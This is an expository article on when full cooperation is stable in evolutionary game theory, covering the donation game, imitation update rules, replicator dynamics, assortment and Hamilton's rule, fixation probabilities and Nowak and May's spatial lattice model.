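# When full cooperation is stable in evolving populations of cooperators and defectors

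## The game, the update rules and the meaning of "stable"

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how strategies become more or less common in a population according to the payoffs they earn. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 to study animal behaviour. Biologists interpret the spread of a strategy as reproduction, but the same equations also describe people who imitate one another.

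Cooperation, which here means paying a cost so that someone else benefits, is one of the field's long-standing problems. Hauert's *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* gives the example of musk oxen that line up to defend their young. Each ox would be safer in the second row, but if every ox steps back, the line falls apart. Groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors, but within a group, defectors do better than cooperators. If everyone in a population cooperates, how large must the benefit be, relative to the cost, for them to keep cooperating?

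### The donation game

In the donation game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The table shows what the row player earns.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each, and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns −1 and the defector earns 3. Defecting therefore earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. The gain is 1 in both cases because a defector avoids the cost c. Two players who each consider only their own payoff will both defect and earn 0, although they would earn 2 each if both cooperated.

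The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. In any prisoner's dilemma, a player earns the most by defecting against a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual defection, and the least by cooperating with a defector. The gain from defecting can depend on whether the opponent cooperates or defects. In the donation game it is c in both cases, which matters a good deal for what "stable" means.

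In a well-mixed population, any player is equally likely to meet any other. In a structured population, the players sit on the nodes of a network, play only with their neighbours, and add up the payoffs. A cooperator with k neighbours, m of whom cooperate, earns mb − kc, while a defector in the same place would earn mb. The defector would always earn more there, but a cooperator can earn more than a defector elsewhere in the network if it has more cooperating neighbours. For example, with the numbers above and four neighbours each, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 5, while a defector with one earns 3.

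### From payoffs to copying

Payoffs matter only because they affect who copies whom. Theorists usually convert a player's payoff π into a fitness, which is the player's weight in the random choice of whom to copy. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) uses the linear form 1 + βπ, and *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) uses exp(βπ), where β is the selection strength. When β is small, the two formulas give nearly the same fitness. At β = 0.01, a payoff of 5 gives 1.05 by the first and 1.051 by the second, but at β = 1 it gives 6 and about 148. The exponential form is practical because it stays positive even for a cooperator with a large negative payoff.

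Weak selection is the limit in which β goes to zero. Updating is then almost random, and payoffs bias it by an amount proportional to β. Theorists use this limit mainly because it simplifies the mathematics. At β = 0 the process is neutral drift, which is well understood, and the game adds a small correction to it. Nowak and colleagues also argue that the assumption is realistic for humans, because people rarely have everything at stake in one game. However, results for weak selection may not hold when selection is stronger. When Wang and colleagues ran one game on a lattice of 100 × 100 players, the population drifted quickly to a single strategy at β = 0.01 but settled into a persistent mixture at β = 0.1.

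An update rule fixes who copies whom, and how payoffs enter. Five rules come up again and again:

- Under pairwise comparison, a random player looks at one random neighbour and adopts its strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own. In a variant that Hauert describes, a player copies only a neighbour who earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference.
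- Under death–birth updating, a random player gives up its strategy and takes that of a neighbour, and each neighbour's chance of being the model is proportional to its fitness.
- Under birth–death updating, a player from anywhere in the population, whose chance of selection is proportional to its fitness, passes its strategy to a random neighbour.
- Imitation updating works like death–birth updating, except that the player's own strategy also competes, weighted by the player's own fitness.
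- Under copy-the-best, a player compares itself with all its neighbours and takes the strategy of whoever earned most. Chance plays no part.

An example shows how much the rules differ. Suppose everyone has four neighbours, with b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.1. The player chosen to update its strategy is a defector with one cooperating neighbour, so it earns 3. That neighbour's other three neighbours cooperate, so it earns 5. The three defecting neighbours have only defectors around them and earn 0. In the linear form, fitness is 1.5 for the cooperating neighbour, 1 for each defecting neighbour and 1.3 for the player itself.

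Under death–birth updating, the player becomes a cooperator with probability 1.5/4.5, or 33%, compared with 25% by chance. Under imitation, the probability is 1.5/5.8, or about 26%, compared with 20% by chance. Under pairwise comparison, the player picks the cooperator one time in four and then copies it 55% of the time, so the probability is about 14%, compared with 12.5% by chance. Under copy-the-best, the player always becomes a cooperator. Under birth–death updating, the probability can't be calculated from the neighbourhood alone, because the cooperating neighbour's chance of reproducing depends on the fitness of everyone in the population.

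In a population without structure, death–birth, imitation and birth–death updating produce almost the same dynamics. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) showed in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* that the three rules produce very different dynamics on networks.

### Why full cooperation is always a resting point

Under all five rules, a player can only keep its strategy or take on one that another player already has. If everyone cooperates, there is no other strategy to copy, so full cooperation persists for any b and c. The same holds for full defection. In *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure*, Allen and McAvoy (2018) state this for a very broad class of models with two competing types and a fixed population size. Without mutation, the two uniform states are absorbing, meaning that the process never leaves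 them, and every mixed state is transient. The main requirement is that at least one position in the population can eventually spread its type to all the others.

Full cooperation would be a resting point even if b were smaller than c, so showing that it is one establishes very little. Stability depends on what happens after a defector appears through mutation, a copying error or experimentation. Researchers have defined this precisely in four ways, and "stable" and "favoured" can refer to any of them.

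### Four tests

The classical approach treats the population as infinite and lets the share of cooperators, x, change smoothly according to a differential equation. The standard choice is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average. Full cooperation counts as stable if it is asymptotically stable, meaning that x returns to 1 after a small drop. For two strategies the equation has the form dx/dt = x(1 − x)·L(x), where L(x) is the advantage of cooperators over defectors when their share is x. The factor x(1 − x) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so both are resting points. For x = 1 to be stable, L must be positive just below 1. In a well-mixed population that plays the donation game, L equals −c everywhere, so full cooperation is unstable. *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) derives an equation of the same form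 for regular networks under weak selection, with a different L for each update rule.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, in a population that uses it, a small fraction of players with another strategy does worse than the residents. In a well-mixed population with two strategies, this is equivalent to asymptotic stability, except when there are ties. On a network, the invaders' success also depends on their surroundings. *Evolutionary stability on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2008) analyzes what happens to a few mutants scattered at random. The mutants quickly form small clusters, and then their overall share slowly rises or falls. The resident strategy is evolutionarily stable if that share falls.

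They checked the theory on simulated populations of 10,000 players. In each run they switched 100 random players to the mutant strategy, let each player update five times on average, and counted the mutants. Over 10,000 runs per setting, the counts agreed well with the theory on random regular networks, but not on a lattice with six neighbours per player, which has many triangles that pair approximation ignores.

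The same paper contains a game in which a strategy is the unique best reply to itself but can still be invaded. Two residents each earn 2 when they play each other, while a mutant earns 1 against a resident, who earns 0. The mutant dies out in a well-mixed population but spreads on a network where each player has three neighbours, because there it competes with the residents whose payoffs it has lowered.

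Finite populations need a different measure, because chance can let a single defector take over when selection is against it or eliminate it when selection favours it. That measure is the fixation probability, the chance that one player's strategy takes over the whole population. If payoffs have no influence, a newcomer in a random position takes over with probability 1/N, where N is the population size, or 1% in a population of 100. Many authors hold that selection favours cooperation if ρC, the fixation probability of a single cooperator among defectors, exceeds 1/N. Others compare ρC with ρD, the fixation probability of a single defector among cooperators. The two criteria can disagree, because ρC and ρD may both lie above 1/N or both below it. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* treats the first case as instability and the second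 as bistability, alongside the two cases in which selection favours one strategy.

ρC is also less relevant to stability, because it measures how easily a cooperator takes over a population of defectors. The durability of full cooperation depends on ρD. Allen and McAvoy show that both fixation probabilities are positive throughout their class of models, so if defectors keep appearing, one of them will eventually take over.

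The remaining test builds those repeated arrivals into the model. With a small probability, a player who revises its strategy picks one at random instead of copying. The population then never settles permanently, so the test uses the average share of cooperators over a long time. Cooperation succeeds if this average is above one half, the share that random switching alone would produce. As mutation becomes very rare, the population spends nearly all its time in either full cooperation or full defection. If mutation has no bias, and players update equally often in both states, the fraction of time in full cooperation is ρC/(ρC + ρD). With ρC at 1.2% and ρD at 0.8%, that is 60%. Cooperators thus average more than half exactly when ρC exceeds ρD, and Allen and McAvoy prove a general version of this equivalence. A population can pass this test and still keep switching between full cooperation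 and full defection.

### Where the tests agree and where they part

For the donation game on large regular networks under weak selection, all four tests give the same result. With death–birth updating, for instance, the condition is b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that ρC > 1/N and ρD < 1/N under this condition, and in two papers Ohtsuki and Nowak found the same threshold for asymptotic stability and resistance to invasion.

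The reason lies in the shape of L. For death–birth updating and any game with two strategies, Ohtsuki and colleagues find that L is a straight line in x. Its slope is proportional to the payoff for mutual cooperation, plus that for mutual defection, minus the two payoffs from a mixed encounter. In the donation game this is (b − c) + 0 − b + c, which is zero. The line is flat, so cooperators have the advantage at every share or at none. In most other games the line slopes, and each test amounts to checking its sign at a different point. Their conditions for fixation, rearranged, give the following:

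| Condition | L must be positive at |
|---|---|
| Full cooperation is asymptotically stable; a few defectors cannot invade | x = 1 |
| A single defector's fixation probability is below 1/N | x = 2/3 |
| ρC exceeds ρD; cooperators average more than half under rare, unbiased mutation | x = 1/2 |
| A single cooperator's fixation probability is above 1/N | x = 1/3 |

The entry of one third is known as the 1/3 rule, which Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues established for well-mixed populations in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004). Most new lineages die out while still small, so a newcomer's prospects depend more on its advantage at small shares than on its advantage at large ones.

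These points can be far enough apart to change whether full cooperation counts as stable. Ohtsuki and Nowak give a prisoner's dilemma, with death–birth updating and three neighbours each, in which cooperators have the advantage only when their share is above 5/7. Full cooperation is asymptotically stable in this game, and a few defectors cannot invade. But 5/7 is more than 2/3, so in a finite population under weak selection a single defector is more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer would be. Cooperation also fails every other condition in the table. The same conflict can arise outside networks. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* proves that, for any finite population size, selection can sometimes oppose a mutant's invasion and yet favour its fixation.

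The two results are compatible because they apply in different regimes. The differential equation is a good approximation when the population size times the selection strength is far above 1, so payoffs affect the outcome more than chance does. The fixation conditions hold when that product is small, so a defector's lineage can spread by chance through the range of frequencies where selection works against it.

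## Well-mixed populations and the replicator equation

The simplest case is a very large population in which anyone may meet anyone. In this case, the replicator equation can be derived from a copying rule in a few lines. In the donation game, changing b/c alone cannot make full cooperation stable. Something else must change, such as who meets whom or another aspect of the payoffs.

### From copying to an equation

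Suppose each player occasionally compares its payoff with that of one other player chosen at random. If the other player earned more, the first player copies the other's strategy with probability σ times the difference in payoffs, where σ is a constant small enough to keep this probability below 1. Otherwise, the first player keeps its strategy.

Let x be the share of cooperators, and let π_C and π_D be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The chance that a revising player is a defector who looks at a cooperator is (1 − x)x. The chance that it is a cooperator who looks at a defector is x(1 − x), which is the same. If cooperators earn more, only defectors switch, and x rises at the rate σx(1 − x)(π_C − π_D). If defectors earn more, only cooperators switch, and x falls at the rate σx(1 − x)(π_D − π_C). One formula covers both cases:

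dx/dt = σx(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)

One unit of time is the time in which each player revises once on average. Since σ affects only the speed, theorists usually leave it out, which gives the replicator equation for two strategies that Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) gives the version for any number of strategies, in which each strategy's growth rate is its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

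Real players would compare the payoffs they happened to earn, which depend partly on luck. *Mean Dynamics*, a chapter of an online book on agent-based models, derives the same equation for players who compare payoffs from one encounter each. For any two realised payoffs, the chance of copying in one direction minus the chance of copying in the other is σ times the payoff difference, whatever its sign, so the luck averages out. The chapter also reaches the replicator equation when players look only at the other player's payoff and copy more readily the higher it is, or look only at their own and copy more readily the lower it is.

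The proportionality matters for this result. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, asked how a player with almost no memory should choose if it can see one other player's action and payoff each round. He looked for rules that never lower the player's expected payoff, whatever the actions pay. All such rules involve only imitation, and the best one copies better performers with probability proportional to how much better they did.

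The more obvious rule, always copying someone who earned more, fails Schlag's test. Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a risky one pays 6 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, for an average of 4.8. A player of the safe action who looks at a player of the risky one switches 80% of the time, but a player of the risky action who looks at a player of the safe one switches only 20% of the time. The risky action therefore spreads despite its lower average. Under proportional copying, the chance of switching is 0.8 × 1 × σ = 0.8σ from safe to risky and 0.2 × 5 × σ = σ from risky to safe, so the safe action spreads.

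### The donation game

In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors meet cooperators equally often. A cooperator earns bx − c on average and a defector earns bx. The benefit cancels out of the difference, and (without σ)

dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x)

This is negative for every mixture and every value of b/c, so a population that starts just short of full cooperation moves away from it and ends in full defection.

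The benefit b can affect how fast cooperation declines. If players compare payoffs from single encounters, the largest possible gap is b + c, between a defector who has just received b and a cooperator who has just lost c. The copying probability cannot exceed 1, so σ can be at most 1/(b + c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the maximum σ is 1/4, and at that value cooperators fall from 99% to 50% of the population after about 18 revisions per player and to 1% after another 18. With b = 99 and c = 1, the fall from 99% to 50% takes about 460 revisions per player at the maximum σ.

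With b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoff drops from 1.98 to 0.02 as cooperators fall from 99% to 1% of the population, even though every player who switched did so because a defector was earning more. This is compatible with Schlag's result because his players judge a switch by its immediate effect on their own expected payoff and ignore its effect on the future state of the population. An earlier version of his paper, also titled *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, arrives at the same rule for players who meet at random in a game.

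### Noisy copying

Under the pairwise comparison rule with the exponential formula, which physicists call the Fermi rule, players sometimes copy someone who earned less. When a defector looks at a cooperator, it switches with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ = π_C − π_D. When a cooperator looks at a defector, it switches with probability 1 − p. The net flow is therefore proportional to 2p − 1, which equals tanh(βΔ/2). Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, obtain for large populations

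dx/dt = x(1 − x)·tanh(βΔ/2)

Tanh has the same sign as its argument and stays between −1 and 1. In the donation game Δ is −c, so x still falls at every mixture. With c = 1, the decline from 99% to 50% takes about 92 revisions per player at β = 0.1, 10 at β = 1 and just under 5 at β = 10. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) points out that this equation is not exactly the replicator equation. It has the same form only under weak selection, where tanh(βΔ/2) is close to βΔ/2.

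Cooperation also declines under the rule that failed Schlag's test, in which players compare single encounters and always copy whoever earned more. For the donation game, the equation is then dx/dt = −x(1 − x)[x² + (1 − x)²], which does not depend on b or c.

Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that under any imitation dynamics in which a strategy with a higher payoff has a higher growth rate, a stable resting point must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Full cooperation in the donation game therefore cannot be stable, because a lone defector gains c. With three or more strategies, the copying rule matters more. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that for nearly all copying rules that are not linear in the payoff difference, there are games in which a strategy survives even though a player who randomised among other strategies would always earn more on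 average.

### Assortment

The benefit cancelled out because cooperators and defectors were equally likely to meet a cooperator. Suppose instead that a player meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. A cooperator then meets cooperators with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets them with probability (1 − r)x. The payoffs are

π_C = b[r + (1 − r)x] − c and π_D = b(1 − r)x

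and their difference is rb − c. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(rb − c), so full cooperation is asymptotically stable if

b/c > 1/r

The payoff difference does not depend on x, so the same condition also lets cooperators spread from any starting share. With b = 3 and c = 1, the critical value of r is 1/3. The table shows the payoffs when 90% of the population cooperates.

| r | Cooperator meets a cooperator | Defector meets a cooperator | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
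|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 1.70 | 2.70 |
| 0.25 | 92.5% | 67.5% | 1.775 | 2.025 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 45% | 1.85 | 1.35 |

Assortment does little for the cooperators in this population, who already meet mostly cooperators. It mainly reduces how often defectors meet cooperators they can exploit.

The derivation treats r as a given constant, but a single cooperator in a population of defectors has no other cooperator to meet, so something must first bring a few cooperators together. The derivation also assumes that players copy from the whole population, even though they do not play with everyone equally often. On a network, players usually play with their neighbours and copy them too, so Ohtsuki and Nowak's replicator equation for networks accounts for both.

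### Hamilton's rule and the meaning of its letters

Rearranging the condition gives rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed it in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. In his theory, r is genetic relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Natural selection therefore favors helping a full sibling if b/c is above 2, and a first cousin if it is above 8.

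In *Transforming the Dilemma*, Taylor and Nowak (2007) have players meet at random, add r times the partner's payoff to each player's own, and divide the sum by 1 + r. For the donation game, this gives the same condition, r > c/b, but for other prisoner's dilemmas the two methods give different conditions. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. By Taylor and Nowak's method, full cooperation is stable if r is above 2/3. If r is instead the chance of meeting one's own type, full cooperation is stable if r is above 1/2.

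Argasinski and Rudnicki (2019) write in *Beyond classical Hamilton's Rule* that most researchers accept the rule, under which altruism spreads only if relatedness times benefit exceeds cost, but disagree strongly about what the three terms mean. Some define relatedness as the probability that the recipient carries the gene for cooperation. Others define it as a regression coefficient, which in a population of cooperators and defectors is the difference between a cooperator's and a defector's chance of meeting a cooperator.

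The table above shows that these definitions can give very different values. At r = 0.5, a cooperator's partner is a cooperator 95% of the time, and a defector's partner is a cooperator 45% of the time. The difference, 0.5, is the correct value to use in the rule, which then predicts that cooperation spreads only when b/c exceeds 2. Using 0.95 instead would wrongly predict that it spreads whenever b/c exceeds 1.05.

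Cost and benefit are just as ambiguous outside the donation game. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating costs 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and it gives the partner 3 or 4 respectively. So c/b is 2/3 in a population of cooperators and 1/4 in a population of defectors. Taylor and Nowak's method yields the same two thresholds. Cooperators resist invasion if r is above 2/3, defectors resist it if r is below 1/4, and in between the two types coexist. Cost and benefit are therefore well defined only for a specified population. A regression can still produce a single b and c for any given mixture, but those values change as the mixture does, so the rule no longer predicts the outcome from fixed quantities.

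Argasinski and Rudnicki find a further problem in the roles players take. In their model a player is either a donor, who can help at some risk to its life, or a receiver. If cooperators and defectors take the donor's role at different rates, the condition gains a third term in addition to cost and benefit. This can't happen in the donation game, because every player is donor and receiver at once.

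### When the starting share decides

In the donation game defecting gains c against anyone. In a stag hunt the best choice depends on the partner. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, describe the difference in terms of greed and fear. In a prisoner's dilemma players have both motives for defecting, the hope of exploiting a cooperator and the fear of being exploited. In a stag hunt only the fear remains. Traulsen and colleagues use these payoffs:

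| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 1 |
| Defect | 3 | 2 |

In a well-mixed population, a cooperator earns 4x + (1 − x) = 1 + 3x, and a defector earns 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x. The two payoffs are equal at x = 1/2. If 60% cooperate, cooperators earn 2.8 and defectors earn 2.6, so the population moves to full cooperation. If 40% cooperate, cooperators earn 2.2 and defectors earn 2.4, so it moves to full defection. Full cooperation is asymptotically stable, but a population reaches it only if it starts above x = 1/2.

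Lowering the payoff for mutual cooperation from 4 to 3.5 raises the tipping point to 2/3. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) call a strategy risk dominant if it takes over from the larger range of starting shares. At a payoff of 3.5, defection is risk dominant, although mutual cooperation still has a much higher payoff than mutual defection.

Repetition can turn the donation game into a stag hunt. In Taylor and Nowak's model, two players meet again with probability w after every round. Cooperators play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, while defectors always defect. Two cooperators each earn (b − c)/(1 − w) in total, on average. A defector exploits a cooperator only once and earns b. Full cooperation is stable if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to b/c > 1/w.

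This condition resembles the one for assortment but guarantees less. Assortment above the threshold lets cooperators spread from any initial share, whereas under repetition they spread only if their share starts above a tipping point of c(1 − w)/[w(b − c)]. With b = 3 and c = 1, the tipping point is 50% for w = 0.5 and about 6% for w = 0.9.

### Finite populations

In a population of N players who each play everyone else once, a cooperator can't benefit from its own cooperation. If there are j cooperators, each of them meets j − 1 others, while each defector meets all j. The totals are

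π_C = (j − 1)b − (N − 1)c and π_D = jb

so that π_C − π_D = −b − (N − 1)c. This would be zero at b/c = 1 − N, which is the critical ratio under pairwise comparison. For N = 20 it is −19. Since it is negative, no positive ratio is enough. Raising b even makes matters worse for cooperators, because it makes the one extra cooperator that each defector meets more valuable. The effect fades as the population grows. Per encounter, a cooperator's disadvantage is c + b/(N − 1), which approaches the c of the replicator equation.

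Because the payoff difference is the same for every j, the fixation probability has a simple form that holds at any selection strength. With A = β[b + (N − 1)c], the formula of Traulsen and colleagues gives k cooperators a chance of

(e^(kA) − 1)/(e^(NA) − 1)

of taking over the population. The authors tested it in simulations with N = 20, running 10,000 for each setting. Their prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 and with 2 added to every payoff, which makes no difference when players compare payoffs. The simulations matched the formula closely.

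At β = 0.01, a single cooperator among 19 defectors takes over with a probability of about 0.4%, and a single defector among 19 cooperators with a probability of 19%. A neutral newcomer would have a 5% chance. When 10 of the 20 are cooperators, they take over only 11% of the time, and at β = 0.1 their chance is below one in a billion.

Finite size also makes the tipping point of the stag hunt less sharp. With 20 players and the payoffs in the table above, the two strategies earn the same when there are 11 cooperators. This is one more than half because cooperators do not play against themselves. Starting from 14 cooperators, the population reaches full cooperation with a probability of 72% at β = 0.01, slightly more than the 70% expected from chance alone, and 91% at β = 0.1. Starting from 8 cooperators, the probabilities are 33% and 9%.

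### When everyone updates at once

In all these models, players update one at a time or in small numbers. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) proves results for the case where everyone updates simultaneously. In each generation, every player plays everyone else, then picks another player at random. If that player earned more, the first player copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

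For the donation game, their theorem implies that a population with at least one defector ends in full defection, because defectors always earn more and so never switch to cooperation. A lone defector in a population of 20 is therefore certain to take over, whereas under the Fermi rule at β = 0.01 it would do so with a probability of 19%.

The theorem also gives an upper bound on how long the collapse takes. For b = 3 and c = 1, a population of 1,000 that starts with 90% cooperators loses all of them within about 460 generations with a probability of at least 99%. The true time is shorter, because the proof treats the share of defectors as if it stayed at its initial 10%. For a given starting share, the bound grows logarithmically with population size.

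For the stag hunt, Cooper and colleagues prove that a large population above the tipping point reaches full cooperation, also in a time that grows with the logarithm of its size. A population exactly at the tipping point never changes. With the payoffs in the table and 20 players, for example, 11 cooperators and 9 defectors all earn the same, so nobody has a reason to copy anyone else.

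## A lattice on which players copy their best-scoring neighbour

If players interact only with their neighbours, cooperators in a cluster mostly meet other cooperators, an assortment that a well-mixed population lacks. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May published a model in which this is enough to sustain cooperation, although the players have no memory and nothing is random after the starting arrangement.

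### The rules

Each site of a square lattice holds one player. In each generation, every player plays one game with each of its eight neighbours and one with itself, and adds up its payoffs. A cooperator gets 1 from a cooperator, a defector gets b from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Then every player simultaneously adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours.

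In this section, b is the temptation payoff, not the donation benefit, so a larger b hurts cooperators. Nowak and May mostly studied values between 1 and 2. Their game is slightly more favourable to cooperators than a true prisoner's dilemma, because cooperators and defectors both earn 0 against a defector. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, calls this version a "weak" prisoner's dilemma.

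Self-play makes more sense if each site holds a group whose members all use the same strategy, since it looks strange for a single individual. Including it affects the results.

Players copy whichever neighbour scored most, so small changes in b usually change nothing. A cooperator's score is a whole number and a defector's is a whole number times b, so the ranking can change only when b passes a ratio of two small whole numbers. *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games* (2017) points out that between two consecutive values of this kind, the same starting arrangement always develops in the same way.

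### One defector among cooperators

Suppose everyone cooperates except one player. The defector has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8b. Each of those neighbours meets one defector and eight cooperators, counting itself, and earns 8. The players in the next ring meet only cooperators and earn 9. Each neighbour of the defector can copy either the defector or a player in the next ring, so it defects only if 8b > 9, or b > 9/8.

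For b between 1 and 9/8, the defector therefore doesn't spread, but it never switches back either, because it earns more than its neighbours. Two adjacent defectors, however, do disappear. Each has only seven cooperating neighbours and earns 7b, while some of the cooperators next to it earn 8, so both switch back if b < 8/7.

If b is above 9/8, the lone defector turns into a 3×3 block of defectors. The one in the centre now earns 0, the four in the middle of the sides earn 3b, and the four at the corners earn 5b. The cooperators around the block earn 6, 7 or 8, depending on how many defectors they touch, and those one step further out earn 9. What happens next depends on how 5b compares with these numbers:

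- If 5b < 7, all the defectors except the one in the centre find a better-scoring cooperator next to them and switch. The block shrinks to one defector, which spreads again, and the cycle repeats every two generations.
- If 5b is between 7 and 8, only the corners switch. The remaining cross of five defectors shrinks to one defector in the next generation, so the cycle takes three generations.
- If 5b is between 8 and 9, nobody switches and the block stays as it is.
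- If 5b > 9, all 16 cooperators around the block switch, and it grows to 5×5.

Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, follows the same sequence for a version without self-play. Self-play adds 1 to every cooperator's score and nothing to a defector's, so the numerator of each threshold is one larger with self-play than without it.

| Event | With self-play | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|
| A lone defector spreads to its neighbours | b > 9/8 | b > 1 |
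| The 3×3 block shrinks by way of a cross | b > 7/5 | b > 6/5 |
| The 3×3 block stays as it is | b > 8/5 | b > 7/5 |
| The 3×3 block grows | b > 9/5 | b > 8/5 |
| Cooperators stop advancing along a straight boundary | b > 2 | b > 5/3 |

The range of temptation values in which a lone defector stays alone exists only because of self-play. Without self-play, any temptation above 1 produces a block of nine defectors, at least temporarily.

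### A cluster of cooperators among defectors

A lone cooperator among defectors earns 1 from playing itself, while each neighbour earns b, so it disappears in one generation, and cooperators have to start in a cluster to survive.

In a 2×2 cluster, each cooperator earns 4. The defectors along its sides touch two cooperators and earn 2b, and those at its corners earn b. If b < 2, every defector touching the cluster switches to cooperation, and the cluster grows to 4×4, then 6×6, and so on, but if b > 2, the cluster disappears.

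The last row of the table comes from a long straight boundary. A defector there has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. The cooperators opposite have three defecting neighbours and earn 6, so the defectors switch if b < 2. When b is between 2 and 3, the defectors outscore the cooperators opposite, but those cooperators don't switch because the cooperators behind them earn 9, so the boundary doesn't move.

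Nowak also describes a less regular way for cooperators to spread. In the version without self-play, with b between 3/2 and 5/3, a group of ten cooperators can travel through a population of defectors without growing. If two such groups collide, they can start an expansion of cooperators.

Growing clusters do not usually bring about full cooperation. When Nowak started simulations from random arrangements at b = 1.1, most players ended up cooperating, but isolated lines of defectors remained. With self-play included again, each defector in a straight line one player wide has six cooperating neighbours and earns 6b, while the cooperators beside it earn 6. The defectors keep defecting because they outscore these cooperators. The cooperators beside the line keep cooperating unless 6b > 9, because their cooperating neighbours one row further out earn 9.

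### Between 1.8 and 2

When b is between 9/5 and 2, defector blocks and cooperator clusters can both grow. Defectors gain at the corners of a block, where they earn 5b and competing cooperators earn 9. Cooperators gain along straight sides, where they earn 6 and defectors earn 3b. For example, a lone defector grows into a 5×5 block. The defector in the middle of each side then switches to cooperation, while the corner defectors convert the cooperators around them. The block breaks up into an intricate pattern that keeps growing.

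*Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, another chapter of the online book on agent-based models, reproduces the original simulation with b = 1.85 and 90% cooperators at the start. Clusters of both types expand, collide and fragment, and the share of cooperators fluctuates around 31.8%. Most starting arrangements lead to the same share, but when b is below 9/5, the final share depends a good deal on the starting arrangement.

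Full cooperation is not stable in this regime, since a single defector is enough to replace about two thirds of the cooperators. *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games* reports that the average share of cooperators drops abruptly from between 70% and 90% to about 30% as b passes 9/5. In *Phase Transition in Evolutionary Games*, Cao and Hwa found cooperator clusters of all sizes when b is between 1.8 and 2. They compared the shift from cooperators to defectors as b rises through this range to a phase transition in physics.

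On a finite lattice the pattern must eventually repeat itself or stand still, because there are only finitely many arrangements and each determines the next. Nowak notes that this can take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

### Five regimes with four neighbours

*Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, 2002) does the same kind of analysis for players with four neighbours and no self-play. It allows any prisoner's dilemma payoffs and compares the scores of the cooperators and defectors who can face each other across a boundary. The three most important comparisons are whether a cooperator with two, three or four cooperating neighbours earns more than a defector with one, two or three, respectively.

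If all three answers are yes, cooperators end up in the majority. If only the third answer is no, defectors can break up the cooperators' territory, and the pattern never settles. Further similar comparisons determine the remaining regimes.

The table gives the ranges that Schweitzer and colleagues calculated for Nowak and May's payoffs. The last column comes from putting the donation game's payoffs into Schweitzer and colleagues' inequalities.

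| Regime | Outcome | Temptation b in Nowak and May's game | Benefit-to-cost ratio in the donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperators are the majority, in large areas | 1 to 4/3 | above 4 |
| B | Cooperators are a minority in a pattern that keeps changing | 4/3 to 3/2 | never occurs |
| C | Cooperators survive only in small clusters | 3/2 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| D | Defectors take over, except across a perfectly straight boundary | does not occur below 2 | 4/3 to 2 |
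| E | Defectors take over from any start | does not occur below 2 | 1 to 4/3 |

In simulations on a 40 × 40 lattice, Schweitzer and colleagues placed a cluster of nine cooperators among defectors. The cooperators grew to about 52% of the population with payoffs from regime A, but stopped at 13 with payoffs from regime C. The textbook prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 lie on the border between C and D, and cooperators who start in a random arrangement die out.

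Even regime A isn't full cooperation. Cooperators are the majority there from almost any start, but narrow bands of defectors remain between their areas.

### What this means for the benefit-to-cost ratio

Regime B disappears in the donation game because the three comparisons reduce to the same condition. A cooperator with one more cooperating neighbour than a defector receives one more benefit but pays the cost four times, so it earns more if the benefit-to-cost ratio is above 4, however many cooperating neighbours the defector has.

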